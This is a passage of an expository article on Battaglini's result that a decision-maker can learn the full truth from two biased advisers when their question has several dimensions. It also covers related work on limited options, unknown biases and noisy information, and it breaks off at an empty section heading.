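# Full Revelation from Two Biased Advisers: Battaglini's Model of Multidimensional Cheap Talk

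## Cheap talk and the difficulty of learning the truth in one dimension

Battaglini's theorem is a result in game theory about a decision-maker who depends on two biased advisers, both better informed than she is. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that if her question has two or more dimensions and the advisers' biases point in different directions, there is an equilibrium in which she learns the whole truth, however large the biases are.

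Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can verify and that bind no one. Much of what lobbyists tell legislators comes close to this. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999), an early draft of the result, opens with the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives, an example taken from the political scientist David Austen-Smith. The car industry and the environmentalists both knew far more than the House about what the act would do, and both had strong reasons to distort the truth. The industry talked about the economy, mainly lost jobs in car plants, while the environmentalists talked about health and nature and said almost nothing about jobs. As Battaglini reads the debate, the House still learned a good deal from the two groups.

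Almost all the theory before Battaglini modeled such disputes in one dimension, such as how strict the law should be. In one dimension, it is hard to get interested parties to reveal the truth.

### The model

Two senders know the state θ. A receiver does not know it, and has to choose an action y. The state is a point in a space of one or more dimensions, measured by the action it calls for, so that in state θ the receiver's best action is y = θ. Sender i would prefer θ + bi, where bi is his bias. Everyone's payoff falls with the square of the distance from the ideal:

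- receiver: −|y − θ|²
- sender i: −|y − θ − bi|²

On a line, a sender with a bias of 4 wants an action four units above the right one, whatever the state. He also prefers every action strictly between θ and θ + 8 to the right one. This interval, twice as long as the bias, does most of the work in the arguments about one dimension. (In the 1999 draft the outcome is y + θ, so some inequalities there run the other way.)

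The state comes from a probability distribution that all three players know. Both senders observe the state exactly, and each then sends a message without seeing the other's. The receiver reads both messages and acts. The players also know one another's payoffs, including their biases.

The receiver cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding to messages. If she could, her problem would be nearly trivial, because she could announce that she will choose an action that is very bad for everyone, herself included, whenever the reports disagree, and the senders would tell the truth. Without commitment the threat is not credible, because after she receives the reports she will choose the action that looks best to her, which with these payoffs means setting y equal to her expected value of θ. She can still punish a liar, but only if the lie leads her to believe something that makes the punishing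 action her best choice.

The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies a message for each sender in every state, and an action and a belief for the receiver after every pair of messages. Each sender's message must be a best reply to the strategies of the other sender and the receiver, each action must be optimal given the receiver's belief, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. An equilibrium is fully revealing if the receiver always learns the exact state θ. The senders can use any code the receiver can read, but Battaglini shows in the draft that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one in which both senders simply report the state, so it is enough to look for equilibria of that kind.

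Bayes' rule does not apply to events that have probability zero. Suppose both senders are supposed to report the state, but one says 5 and the other says 6. These reports are incompatible, meaning that no state would produce the pair if both senders followed their strategies. The definition then allows the receiver to hold any belief about the state.

### One sender

In a simple example, a single sender has a bias of 0.1, and the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the receiver believed his reports, he would add 0.1 to them. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. No code solves this problem, because if every state had its own message and the receiver decoded it correctly, the sender could send the message for a slightly higher state.

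Vague messages can survive in equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the sender then in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. In the example, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants the response to be 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. He prefers the low message if the state is lower than 0.3 and the high message if it is higher. A third interval does not fit because each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three would need a range longer than 1.2. At a bias of 0.25, even two intervals do not fit, and the sender can convey nothing.

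Under further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel also showed that the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the sender's preferences approach her own. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel turned this into an "outlier principle" for legislatures: the more extreme a committee of specialists, the less the chamber learns from it. But real committees are often extreme, as Battaglini stresses in the draft. Krehbiel himself found a statistically significant ideological bias in a third of the congressional committees he studied. Either Congress does not use committees mainly to inform itself, or the one-dimensional theory is incomplete.

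### Two senders who lean the same way

With a second sender, the receiver can compare two reports. If both senders want a higher action than she does, this is enough for her to learn the state. In the solution from *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), both senders report the state, and the receiver acts on the smaller report.

Suppose the state is 1 and the biases are 3 and 4. If the first sender reports 1, the second can report 5, but the smaller report is still 1 and nothing changes. Or he can report 0, which drags the action down, away from what he wants. No lie helps him, and the same goes for the first sender. The size of the biases plays no part in this. (If both senders want a lower action, the receiver uses the larger report.)

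This arrangement is fragile, though, because it requires that neither sender hear the other's report first. If they report in turn, the first can exaggerate and the second, who also wants a higher action, will go along. Krishna and Morgan proved that with sequential reports no fully revealing equilibrium exists on a line. Battaglini points out that private collusion can also undermine the arrangement. If the two senders meet beforehand and agree to overstate the state by 2, the smaller report is 2 too high, both are better off, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

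### Two senders who lean opposite ways

Now suppose sender 1 wants a lower action and sender 2 a higher one, so that b1 < 0 < b2. The receiver can no longer rely on the smaller report, because sender 1 would understate the truth to lower her action. Nor can she rely on the larger report, because sender 2 would overstate it to raise her action. In 1989, Thomas Gilligan and Krehbiel found an equilibrium for this case in which the receiver learns only part of the truth, but they did not prove that she could do no better.

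A decision maker can learn the truth from two biased advisers even in one dimension. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) showed that a legislature advised by opposed committees can reach full efficiency under the open rule, which leaves it free to choose any policy after hearing the advice. In the draft, Battaglini shows that when states lie between −W and W, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if the advisers' biases, b1 and b2, satisfy |b1| + |b2| ≤ W.

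Suppose sender 1 reports m1 and sender 2 reports a larger number, m2. Each report differs from the other in the direction its sender prefers. The state may be m1, with sender 2 exaggerating, or m2, with sender 1 understating it. The receiver cannot tell which, so her action has to make the lie unprofitable in both cases. If the state is m1, sender 2 gains from any action strictly between m1 and m1 + 2b2. If it is m2, sender 1 gains from any action strictly between m2 − 2|b1| and m2. The receiver therefore needs an action outside both intervals.

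The hardest case is a small disagreement, with both reports close to some number t. The two intervals then merge into one block running from about t − 2|b1| to t + 2b2, and she has to jump clear of it. There is no room above if t is greater than W − 2b2, and no room below if t is less than 2|b1| − W. Some t is squeezed from both sides exactly when W − 2b2 is less than 2|b1| − W, which is to say when |b1| + |b2| exceeds W. If the sum is W or less, one end of the range, either W or −W, always works as a punishment. (When m1 is the larger report, each sender has erred against his own interest, and any action between the two reports will do.)

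With W = 10 and biases of −3 and 4, the absolute values of the biases sum to 7, and full revelation is possible. It is not possible with biases of −6 and 6, because if the reports disagreed slightly around 0, the receiver would have to choose about 12 or −12, both outside the range.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, extended this reasoning to state spaces of any shape. Full revelation fails when, for some pair of states, every action the receiver could reasonably take tempts at least one of the senders. The probabilities of the states don't matter. On an unbounded line, full revelation is always possible because the receiver can always choose an action far enough away to tempt neither sender.

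But this equilibrium depends on what the receiver believes when the reports are incompatible. Suppose again that W = 10 and the biases are −3 and 4, and let the state be 5. If sender 1 reports 5 and sender 2 reports 6, the receiver in Battaglini's equilibrium becomes certain that the state is −10. If the reports were 1 and 2, she would become certain that it was 10, although neither sender reported that number in either case. These beliefs give the senders a reason to be honest, and the definition of equilibrium allows them because incompatible reports never occur in equilibrium. Battaglini calls such equilibria a theoretical possibility, makes no claim that they are plausible, and proposes a test to rule them out.

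### The test of small errors

Suppose each sender independently sees the true state with probability 1 − ε and a random wrong one with small probability ε, without knowing which he has seen. Battaglini counts an equilibrium as stable if it remains an equilibrium for every sufficiently small ε above zero.

The change looks harmless, but it takes away the receiver's freedom to believe what she likes. Honest senders will now sometimes disagree, so Bayes' rule applies to every pair of reports. When she hears 5 and 6, the sensible inference is that one of the senders made a mistake. If wrong observations follow the same distribution as the state itself, with mean zero, then after two different reports her expected value of θ is

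(m1 + m2)(1 − ε) / (2 − ε),

which for small ε is almost exactly the midpoint.

A sender can easily exploit a receiver who chooses near the midpoint of two conflicting reports. Suppose the state is 1, ε is one per cent, and sender 2, whose bias is 4, wants an action of 5. If sender 1 reports 1, sender 2 can report 9, and the receiver will choose about 4.97, so truth-telling breaks down. This happens even when both senders are biased in the same direction, because a receiver who hears 1 and 9 no longer has any reason to choose 1. Battaglini proves in the draft that on a line no truthful fully revealing equilibrium passes the test, whatever the biases and however wide the range of states.

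Some fully revealing equilibria might still be stable, because the argument that each has a truthful equivalent relied on choosing beliefs freely after incompatible reports, which is no longer possible. The senders could use a code in which each one's message fits several scattered states and only the two messages together identify one. In the draft, Battaglini rules out such equilibria only when both biases are large. States that share one sender's message must be at least twice the other sender's bias apart, or the other sender would exploit the ambiguity. When the biases are large, all but one of these states are therefore far out in the distribution, where they have little probability, and the code barely differs from telling the truth.

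Codes can work very well when biases are small. In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) divide a long line into many short cells and assign each cell its own pair of messages, keeping cells that share a message from either sender far apart. With ten messages per sender, a line 1,000 units long splits into 100 cells of 10 units each, and cells that share a message can be kept roughly 100 units apart. A sender who misreports then moves the action by roughly 100 units, which doesn't help him if his bias is 5. Every pair of messages identifies a cell, so the receiver never has to invent a belief. As the senders' errors become rare, she gets as close to the full truth as she likes, provided the line is long enough compared with the biases.

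That seriously qualifies the bad news about one dimension, but it requires all the players to share an elaborate code with no natural connection to the subject. Ambrus and Lu see it more as a guide to designing a consultation than as a description of how advisers behave. In *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, Lu (2017) studied a class of equilibria that excludes such coordination and found that full revelation is impossible within that class, even on a very long line. Ambrus and Lu's code works by having each sender report on a separate, artificial "dimension" of a one-dimensional question, whereas the Clean Air Act had two real dimensions.

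## How two advisers reveal everything in two dimensions

When a question has two dimensions, an adviser may be badly biased about one and unbiased about the other. In the simplest case of Battaglini's theorem, the receiver asks each adviser only about the dimension on which that adviser has no reason to lie.

Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a budget among education, the military and healthcare. Healthcare gets whatever remains, so she chooses only two numbers. A left-wing analyst wants her to spend more on education than she should, and a right-wing analyst wants her to spend more on the military. Suppose the left-wing analyst's bias is (4, 0) and the right-wing analyst's is (0, 4), where the first coordinate is education and the second is the military. These biases are perpendicular. The policymaker can take the education figure from the right-wing analyst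 and the military figure from the left-wing analyst.

Suppose the right budgets are 3 for education and 1 for the military. The left-wing analyst would like 7 and 1, but his report affects only the military budget. He agrees with the policymaker that this budget should be 1, so he has no reason to lie. The same would hold if he wanted 400 more for education instead of 4.

The Clean Air Act debate fits this pattern only loosely. In the equilibrium, the House listens to each group on the issue where the group is unbiased, but in 1977 each group talked mainly about the issue it cared about most. Battaglini still sees his result as support for Austen-Smith's idea that each expert has influence on one dimension and therefore argues about that one.

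Full revelation is also possible when each sender is biased about both budgets. Suppose sender 1 wants to move 3 from education to the military, and sender 2 wants 3 more for each. Sender 1 agrees with the receiver about the total, and sender 2 agrees about the difference between the two budgets, so the receiver can ask sender 1 for the total and sender 2 for the difference. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, describe cases like this as a rotation of the simple one. The logic is the same, but the receiver now has to combine both reports to work out each budget.

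### The general construction

The problem is harder when the biases are not perpendicular. Suppose sender 1 wants 4 more for education, so b1 = (4, 0), and sender 2 wants 2 more for each budget, so b2 = (2, 2). The right answer is again θ = (3, 1).

Asking each sender for the part of θ at right angles to his own bias, the ordinary perpendicular projection, would give sender 1 a reason to lie. Sender 1 would be asked for the military budget, which is 1, and sender 2 for how much more education should get than the military, which is 2. If sender 1 says that the military needs 2, the receiver, who still believes in a gap of 2, raises education to 4. The outcome is (4, 2), and sender 1's loss, the squared distance from his ideal point (7, 1), falls from 16 to 10. Sender 1 has no bias on the military budget, but he gains by overstating it because the lie also raises the education budget, on which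 he is biased.

Battaglini's solution is to choose each sender's question by looking at the other sender's bias. It uses the dot product: b1·θ means multiplying the matching coordinates of b1 and θ and adding the results, which measures how far θ lies in the direction of b1. In the equilibrium:

- sender 1 reports m1 = b2·θ
- sender 2 reports m2 = b1·θ
- the receiver chooses the y that solves b1·y = m2 and b2·y = m1

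If the biases are linearly independent, meaning neither is a multiple of the other, these two equations have exactly one solution. When both senders are honest, the solution is θ.

To see why they are honest, suppose that sender 2 tells the truth. Then b1·y = b1·θ whatever sender 1 reports, which means that b1·(y − θ) = 0. Sender 1 can move the action only at right angles to his own bias. His loss is

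|y − θ − b1|² = |y − θ|² − 2b1·(y − θ) + |b1|² = |y − θ|² + |b1|².

The middle term is zero, and it is the only one through which sender 1 could gain from a lie. He cannot change |b1|², and the remaining term is smallest when y = θ, which is what he gets by telling the truth. The same argument applies to sender 2 with the roles exchanged. The receiver is choosing her ideal action. The size of the bias appears only as a constant, so a sender with a larger bias is less happy with the outcome but has no more reason to lie.

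In the example, sender 1 reports m1 = 8 and sender 2 reports m2 = 12. The receiver solves 2y1 + 2y2 = 8 and 4y1 = 12 for the two budgets, y1 and y2, and gets (3, 1). If sender 1 reports 10 instead, the outcome is (3, 2) and his loss rises from 16 to 17. If sender 2 reports 16 instead, the outcome is (4, 0) and his loss rises from 8 to 10.

Apart from the multipliers, sender 1 reports the total of the two budgets and sender 2 reports the education budget. Because sender 2's report fixes the education budget, sender 1 can use the total only to change the military budget, about which he is unbiased. Sender 2 can only shift money between the two budgets, and he doesn't want to, since he would like the same increase for both. People often summarize the construction by saying that each sender reports only in directions where he shares the receiver's interest. Ambrus and Takahashi explain in a footnote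 that this is correct if the axes are slanted so that each is at right angles to a different sender's bias. The axes need not be at right angles to each other.

### Why no two reports are incompatible

Any two numbers m1 and m2 identify exactly one point, and honest senders would have sent those numbers if the state were that point. A lie therefore looks like an honest report about a different state, so the receiver no longer has to invent a belief to punish it, as she did on the line.

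Battaglini concludes that the equilibrium passes his small-error test, but his argument in the draft overlooks a small effect. A receiver who knows that senders sometimes err should move her action slightly toward what she expected beforehand, which gives the senders a slight reason to exaggerate. This adjustment vanishes as errors become rare, whereas in one dimension even very rare errors completely changed her response to conflicting reports.

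It matters that each sender reports a single number. Battaglini notes in a footnote that there is also an equilibrium in which the senders report both coordinates and the receiver ignores one from each. But two complete reports can contradict each other. Once errors are possible, a contradiction means that someone has made a mistake, and the receiver should no longer ignore it. Vespa and Wilson describe a version that avoids this problem, in which each sender recommends a whole point but exaggerates by a random amount, in a direction that does not affect the number the receiver needs from that sender. In the example, sender 1 could move any amount from the military to education, since this leaves the total unchanged.

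### What the result assumes

The construction rests on four assumptions:

- The state can be any point in the plane. In the budget example, this would have to include negative spending.
- Both senders observe θ exactly.
- All three players know the directions of both biases. The lengths do not matter, since doubling b1 only doubles the number that sender 2 reports.
- The biases are linearly independent.

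Battaglini notes that the senders need not know each other's exact ideal points, as long as they know the directions. The receiver benefits from making sure they know the directions, because otherwise they cannot give her the numbers she needs.

The fourth is a weak requirement. Two directions picked at random in a plane are almost never exactly parallel, which is why Battaglini calls full revelation "generically possible" in the published article: it holds for all biases except a negligible set. On a line, all biases are parallel, so the construction never works there. (Parallel biases in the plane do not rule out full revelation by other means. If they point the same way, Ambrus and Takahashi show, the receiver can simply believe whichever report lies less far in that direction.)

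Even the slightest difference in direction is enough for the proof. With b1 = (4, 0) and b2 = (4, 0.01), the senders want nearly the same thing, and the receiver still learns everything. But she calculates the military budget by dividing the difference between the two reports by 0.01, so an error of 0.1 in m1 would change the result by 10.

The payoffs do not have to be quadratic. For any strictly concave payoff, the actions that a sender prefers to the truth form a convex region. If his payoff is also smooth, the tangent to his indifference curve at the receiver's ideal point touches this region without entering it, so no action on the tangent is better for him than the truth. The receiver can therefore replace his bias vector with the gradient at that point, which is the direction in which his payoff rises fastest. The two directions coincide when payoffs are quadratic but may differ otherwise,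 so two senders whose ideal points lie in the same direction can still reveal everything if their gradients differ. If a payoff has a kink at the receiver's ideal point, several lines can serve as the tangent, which gives several fully revealing equilibria.

Two senders are also enough in more than two dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, there is a direction at right angles to both biases. Neither sender has any reason to mislead the receiver about the coordinate in that direction, so she can ask either of them for it and use the construction for the other two coordinates.

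### Can the senders collude?

The proof shows that neither sender gains by lying alone. They might still do better by lying together. In the example, both prefer (5, 3) to the truth. It is sender 2's ideal point, so his loss falls from 8 to 0, while sender 1's falls from 16 to 8. To reach that point, sender 1 has to report 16 and sender 2 has to report 20.

If the senders only promise each other to do this, sender 1 will break the promise. Once sender 2 has reported 20, education is at 5, and sender 1 would rather have a military budget of 1 than of 3. He can get it by reporting 12, which makes the outcome (5, 1) and reduces his loss from 8 to 4.

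Battaglini proves in the 1999 draft that no such agreement is self-enforcing. Whatever the other sender reports, sender 1's best reply leads to a point on the line through θ in the direction of b1, and sender 2's leads to a point on the line through θ in the direction of b2. The two lines cross only at θ, so if an agreement leads to any other point, at least one sender has a reason to break it. This is an advantage over Krishna and Morgan's one-dimensional arrangement, which collusion can undermine.

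The proof needs quadratic payoffs, because with other concave payoffs the best replies may be curves that cross a second time. It also assumes that the senders cannot make binding agreements. In the example, both senders would gain from an enforceable contract to report 16 and 20, which would give them (5, 3). More generally, whenever two biases are linearly independent, some small move away from the truth benefits both senders.

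### Reports in sequence

The receiver also has to be careful about letting one sender hear the other's report. Suppose sender 1 goes first and reports 16 instead of 8. The receiver will then choose budgets that add up to 8. Sender 2's ideal point, (5, 3), also adds up to 8, so he reports 20 and gets it. Because sender 1 knows how sender 2 will respond, the outcome is the same as under a binding agreement, even though the senders have agreed on nothing.

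Through his report, the first sender can bring about any point on the line through θ in the direction of b2, because the second sender will always choose the available point closest to his own ideal. If b1·b2 is positive, as it is here, sender 1 gains by moving some way along this line toward sender 2's ideal point. If it is negative, he gains by moving the other way. With b2 = (−2, 2), for instance, he would bring about (5, −1), which again cuts his own loss from 16 to 8 but raises sender 2's from 8 to 32. Every move along the line takes sender 1 further from his ideal only when the biases are perpendicular. Battaglini shows that in that case the construction also works when the senders report in sequence.

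The results on collusion and sequential reports come from the 1999 draft. The abstract of Battaglini's August 2000 version still mentions the condition for sequential reports, but the 2002 article's abstract mentions neither result, so it is safer to credit them to the drafts.

Perpendicular biases are sufficient for full revelation when the advisers report in sequence, but Battaglini does not show that they are necessary. Miura (2014), in *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages*, uses different beliefs for the receiver and proves that in two dimensions a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if the advisers have "opposing-biased preferences". Miura also notes that sequential reports can reveal everything on an unbounded line, so Krishna and Morgan's negative result does not cover every one-dimensional question. Kawai (2015), in *Sequential cheap talks*, gives another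 necessary and sufficient condition for multidimensional questions.

### Extreme committees

Battaglini used the theorem to argue against Krehbiel's outlier principle. If a committee's distance from the chamber's ideal point does not matter, an extreme committee can be as informative as a moderate one.

The empirical problem was serious, since Krehbiel had found a significant bias in committees including Armed Services, Foreign Affairs, and Education and Labor. In 1994, John Londregan and James Snyder went further and concluded that the evidence on committees was inconsistent with models built around their expertise. Daniel Diermeier and Timothy Feddersen later offered one answer, in which a committee conveys information by choosing to hold a costly hearing. In Battaglini's model, committees can convey information even when talk is free and their biases are extreme, provided that those biases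 point in different directions.

The model also suggests that a chamber's acceptance of everything a committee proposes is poor evidence of which of them has more power. In the equilibrium, each sender has complete control over the outcome along one dimension, but the receiver has picked that dimension so that the sender's best choice is also the receiver's.

This is a good reply to the claim that extreme committees cannot inform a legislature, but it does not show that they do inform one. A committee with a monopoly on its subject gives the chamber only one report, and the construction requires a second, equally informed source with a different bias. Battaglini accepts that his argument does not refute the rival "distributional" theories, in which committees serve particular interests. He proposes that empirical researchers look for experts whose biases conflict along different dimensions,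 rather than looking only at how far committees' preferences are from the chamber's.

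## When full revelation fails: limited options, unknown biases and imperfect information

Battaglini's construction lets the receiver choose any point in the plane. A real policymaker has a fixed budget and cannot spend a negative amount, and these limits are enough to make incompatible reports possible again.

### Limited options

Suppose again that the policymaker has a total of 10 to divide among education, the military and healthcare. The left-wing analyst reports the military figure and the right-wing analyst reports the education figure. The correct budgets are 6 for education and 3 for the military. If the right-wing analyst reports 9 instead of 6, the two figures add up to 12, which is more than the total budget. Honest analysts would never send this pair, so the policymaker has to decide what to believe, as she did in the one-dimensional case.

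With these two analysts, she can easily avoid this problem by believing that all the money belongs in healthcare whenever the figures exceed the budget. She then spends nothing on either analyst's favorite item, so neither prefers that outcome to the one he gets by telling the truth, however strong his bias.

Now replace the right-wing analyst with an admiral who wants to move 10 from education to the military, so that his bias is (−10, 10). The left-wing analyst wants 10 more for education, a bias of (10, 0). Suppose the analyst reports that all the money should go to education and the admiral reports that it should all go to healthcare. There are two possibilities:

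- The analyst is lying and the state is (0, 0). He gains from any action less than 10 away from his ideal point, (10, 0).
- The admiral is lying and the state is (10, 0). He gains from any action less than about 14 away from his ideal point, (0, 10).

Every feasible budget falls into at least one of these two circles. If the policymaker splits the money evenly between education and healthcare, she rewards a lying analyst. If she gives it all to healthcare or all to the military, she rewards a lying admiral. So there is no fully revealing equilibrium.

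This is the same obstacle as on the line, and Ambrus and Takahashi prove that it is the only one. If there is no pair of states for which the two circles cover every available action, full revelation is possible. Two small circles cannot cover a large set, so full revelation is always possible if the lengths of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. In the budget example this limit is about 7, so an analyst with a bias of (3, 0) and an admiral with a bias of (−2, 2) would not prevent full revelation.

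If the states form a disc of radius 1 and the biases point in different directions, full revelation is possible if and only if neither bias is longer than 1. Suppose sender 1's bias points left and has length 1.1. When the state is the rightmost point of the disc, he prefers every other action to the truth. To keep him honest there, the receiver must choose the rightmost point whenever sender 2 reports it, whatever sender 1 says. But then sender 2 can get that point by reporting it, and in some nearby state he will want to, however small his bias is.

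To get full revelation on a compact (closed and bounded) set however large the biases are, the receiver needs an action that is worst for both senders, meaning one that lies as far as possible against both biases. Spending everything on healthcare is such an action for the left-wing and right-wing analysts. No such action exists for the left-wing analyst and the admiral, because the analyst's worst budgets contain no education spending, while the admiral's worst budget spends everything on education.

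A corner can be the worst point for a range of bias directions, whereas a point on a smooth edge can be the worst for only one. On a disc, or any other compact set with a smooth boundary, full revelation is therefore impossible with arbitrarily large biases unless they point in the same direction. Battaglini found full revelation to be generically possible, but here it is impossible for all but a negligible set of directions.

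Ambrus and Takahashi show that where full revelation fails, there are two regions of states and a fixed distance such that, in every equilibrium, the receiver misses the truth by more than that distance throughout at least one region. Extra rounds of talk can help if biases are moderate, because a sender who lies may then face a random outcome, which the senders dislike. Extra rounds do not help if biases are large enough. Under mild conditions on the distribution of states, some information still gets through however large the biases become, unless they are exactly opposed.

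### Small disagreements

Spending everything on healthcare is a strange response to two reports that differ only slightly. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also study equilibria with "diagonal continuity", meaning that if the two senders observe nearly the same state, the receiver's action must be close to that state. Battaglini's construction in the unlimited plane has this property.

On a compact set in the plane with a smooth boundary, no fully revealing equilibrium keeps the receiver's action close to the senders' reports whenever those reports differ only slightly, unless the biases point in the same direction. This is true even of tiny biases. Suppose the set is a disc, sender 1 wants to go right and sender 2 wants to go up. Near the lower left edge, both want to move into the disc. An action slightly worse for both would have to lie further down and to the left, outside the disc. So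 when their reports differ slightly, the receiver has to choose an action in the interior, past the nearby ones that would tempt the senders to misreport.

How much this matters depends on the size of the biases. Both senders prefer an action that matches the state to any action further from it than twice the longer bias, so on a large disc the receiver's action does not have to jump much further than that. When the biases are slight, the discontinuity remains but is small.

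### Unknown biases

Battaglini's receiver has to know the direction of each adviser's bias. Suppose she believes that the left-wing analyst cares only about education and asks him for the military figure, but his bias is really (4, 1). His report moves the military budget, and he wants that budget to be 1 higher than she does, so he adds 1. If his bias were (400, 100), which has the same direction, he would add 100. The length of his bias therefore affects the outcome when she is wrong about its direction, though it wouldn't if she knew the direction.

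*Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) allows for both limited options and unknown biases. Each sender knows his own bias, but the receiver knows only the range of directions it might take. The bias may also be arbitrarily large. To deter such a sender, the receiver needs an action that lies no further than the truth in any direction his bias might take.

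Their solution is the "min rule". Both senders report the whole state, and the receiver takes the smaller of the two reports along each bias direction. In the budget example, she adopts the smaller education figure and the smaller military figure, and healthcare gets the rest. If the truth is (6, 3) and the left-wing analyst reports (8, 3), the budget stays the same. If he reports (6, 2), he only cuts the military budget. The two smaller figures never exceed the total, which avoids the problem of the impossible 12. Small disagreements between the reports also change the budget only slightly.

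The rule works even if the policymaker doesn't know what each analyst wants, as long as neither wants less than the right amount for education or the military. It extends Krishna and Morgan's one-dimensional rule of acting on the smaller report.

Full revelation does not work with the admiral. Suppose the military should get nothing, and the left-wing analyst reports that education should get 5 while the admiral reports 4. If 4 is right, the policymaker must spend at most 4 on education to deter the analyst from lying. If 5 is right, she must keep military spending at least 5 below education spending to deter the admiral from lying. She cannot tell which report is right, so she must do both, but that would require a negative military budget, of −1 or less.

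Meyer and colleagues turn this into an easy test, which they call the local deterrence condition. It uses arrows that point straight into the set of options from each smooth point on its edge. When the receiver knows the two directions, full revelation is possible in two dimensions if and only if none of these arrows lies strictly between them. If she is unsure of the directions, she uses the two most divergent ones that either sender might have. In the budget triangle, the arrow from the "no military spending" edge points toward more military spending, which is strictly between "more education" and "from education to the military", so the condition fails for the analyst and the admiral. It holds for the left-wing and right-wing analysts because the same arrow coincides with one of their biases.

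The unlimited plane has no edge to check, so the min rule works whenever all the biases that the two senders might have fit into an angle of less than 180 degrees. Full revelation is therefore sometimes possible when the directions of the biases are uncertain, even though Battaglini's construction fails.

The condition concerns only small lies near the edge, but Meyer and colleagues prove that it is enough to deter large lies too. They also prove, under technical assumptions, that whenever full revelation is possible in their model, the receiver can achieve it while reacting only slightly to small disagreements between the senders. If some available action is bad enough for both senders, the receiver can respond to a small disagreement by moving only a short way toward that action.

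This is consistent with Ambrus and Takahashi's result about smooth sets. Meyer and colleagues require the receiver to deter biases of any length, which the earlier result already rules out on a smooth compact set unless the biases point the same way. Meyer and colleagues' positive result is useful for sets with corners, such as the budget triangle, and for some unbounded sets, such as half of a plane.

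However, their equilibria tolerate small mistakes only if nobody expects them. A receiver who knows that her advisers sometimes see a completely wrong state has no reason to choose the smaller figures when their reports disagree. The min rule therefore fails Battaglini's test of small errors, as does believing the smaller report when the state is one-dimensional.

### News on one dimension shifts beliefs about the other

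Even a single adviser agrees with the receiver about any move at right angles to his bias. But if his bias is large, he usually can't be honest about those moves, for reasons Levy and Razin explain in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, a 2004 working paper.

Suppose the policymaker has only the left-wing analyst, and every feasible division of the budget of 10 is equally likely. He is unbiased about the military, so she asks him for the military figure. If he says 4, that leaves 6, and her best guess for education is half of that, 3. If he says 0, her best guess is 5. So he can raise the education budget by understating military needs. With a bias of (10, 0) and a true state of (3, 4), he loses 100 by reporting honestly and 80 by reporting 0.

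Levy and Razin proved that, when the conflict is large enough, a single sender can generically convey no information. The exceptions depend on coincidences, such as the dimensions of agreement and conflict being statistically independent. The published version, *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007), makes the milder claim that the spillover between dimensions "imposes bounds on communication".

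Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) are more optimistic about a single expert. In *Comparative cheap talk*, they show that he can credibly rank several issues under fairly simple conditions, because praising one issue means ranking another lower. Ambrus and Takahashi note that this construction still works with small asymmetries in preferences and probabilities. The two findings are compatible because a small enough asymmetry may do no harm for a given bias, even though a large enough bias can still prevent credible communication for a given asymmetry.

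A second adviser solves the problem if he is perfectly informed. Once the right-wing analyst reports the education figure, the policymaker knows it, so nothing the left-wing analyst says about the military will change her mind about education. Levy and Razin stress that this depends on the two analysts knowing exactly the same thing.

An example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose education and military needs each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is −0.5, and all the distributions are normal. The left-wing analyst observes only the military need, without error, and the right-wing analyst observes only the education need, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If the policymaker expects both to tell the truth, she will give some weight to the military figure when she estimates the education need. Each unit by which the left-wing analyst understates the military need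 then raises the education budget by 0.125. With a bias of 4 he would understate it by about half a unit, and with a bias of 400 by about 49 units. If the standard deviation of the right-wing analyst's error is only 0.1, each unit of understatement raises the education budget by less than 0.007.

A large enough bias spoils honest reporting at any given level of error, though observation that is precise enough for the bias in question nearly restores it. Levy and Razin's theorem covers only one sender. They said they believed it could be extended to several imperfectly informed senders, but they did not prove it.

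### Advisers who see imperfectly

In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, Battaglini (2004) concluded that full revelation is never possible when the experts' information is noisy. The policymaker would like to average both analysts' education figures to reduce the error, but that would give the left-wing analyst influence over the education budget and therefore a reason to misreport.

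The loss can be small, however. As the experts' observations become more precise, the outcome in one equilibrium approaches what the receiver would choose if she knew everything. *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* also shows that the inefficiency vanishes as the number of experts grows, even if each has poor information and all have significant and similar biases.

Ambrus and Lu object that Battaglini's positive result for a multidimensional space depends on a diffuse prior, which treats all states in an infinite space as equally likely, and does not extend to ordinary probability distributions. This restriction is serious because, under a diffuse prior, the policymaker learns nothing about the education need from the military need alone. The assumption therefore removes the correlation that Levy and Razin's argument relies on.

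Ambrus and Lu's code of scattered cells carries over to several dimensions if the players divide the space into small cubes. Their result allows for ordinary distributions if very distant states are rare enough, but it requires each sender to see the exact state most of the time. If both senders always observe the state with a small error, a sender who sees a state near the border of a cell cannot tell which side of the border the other has observed. They may then send a pair of messages that belongs to a distant cell.

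For errors of this kind on a line, Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies. The first is an impartial mediator who passes the reports on if they are close enough to be compatible. Otherwise, the mediator draws a fictitious state from a distribution so spread out that it has no finite mean, and sends the receiver reports that fit it. A lie then carries some risk of an infinite expected loss, so both senders tell the truth, and the receiver learns everything they know even when their errors are large. This remedy needs an unbounded line and advisers who respond to the risk of infinite losses. The second remedy is another round of talk. Sender 1 first announces a way of dividing the line that puts everything sender 2 could have seen into a single cell, and then they use the code. This needs no mediator and also works on a long bounded line, but for a narrower class of errors.

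### How much survives a stricter test on a line

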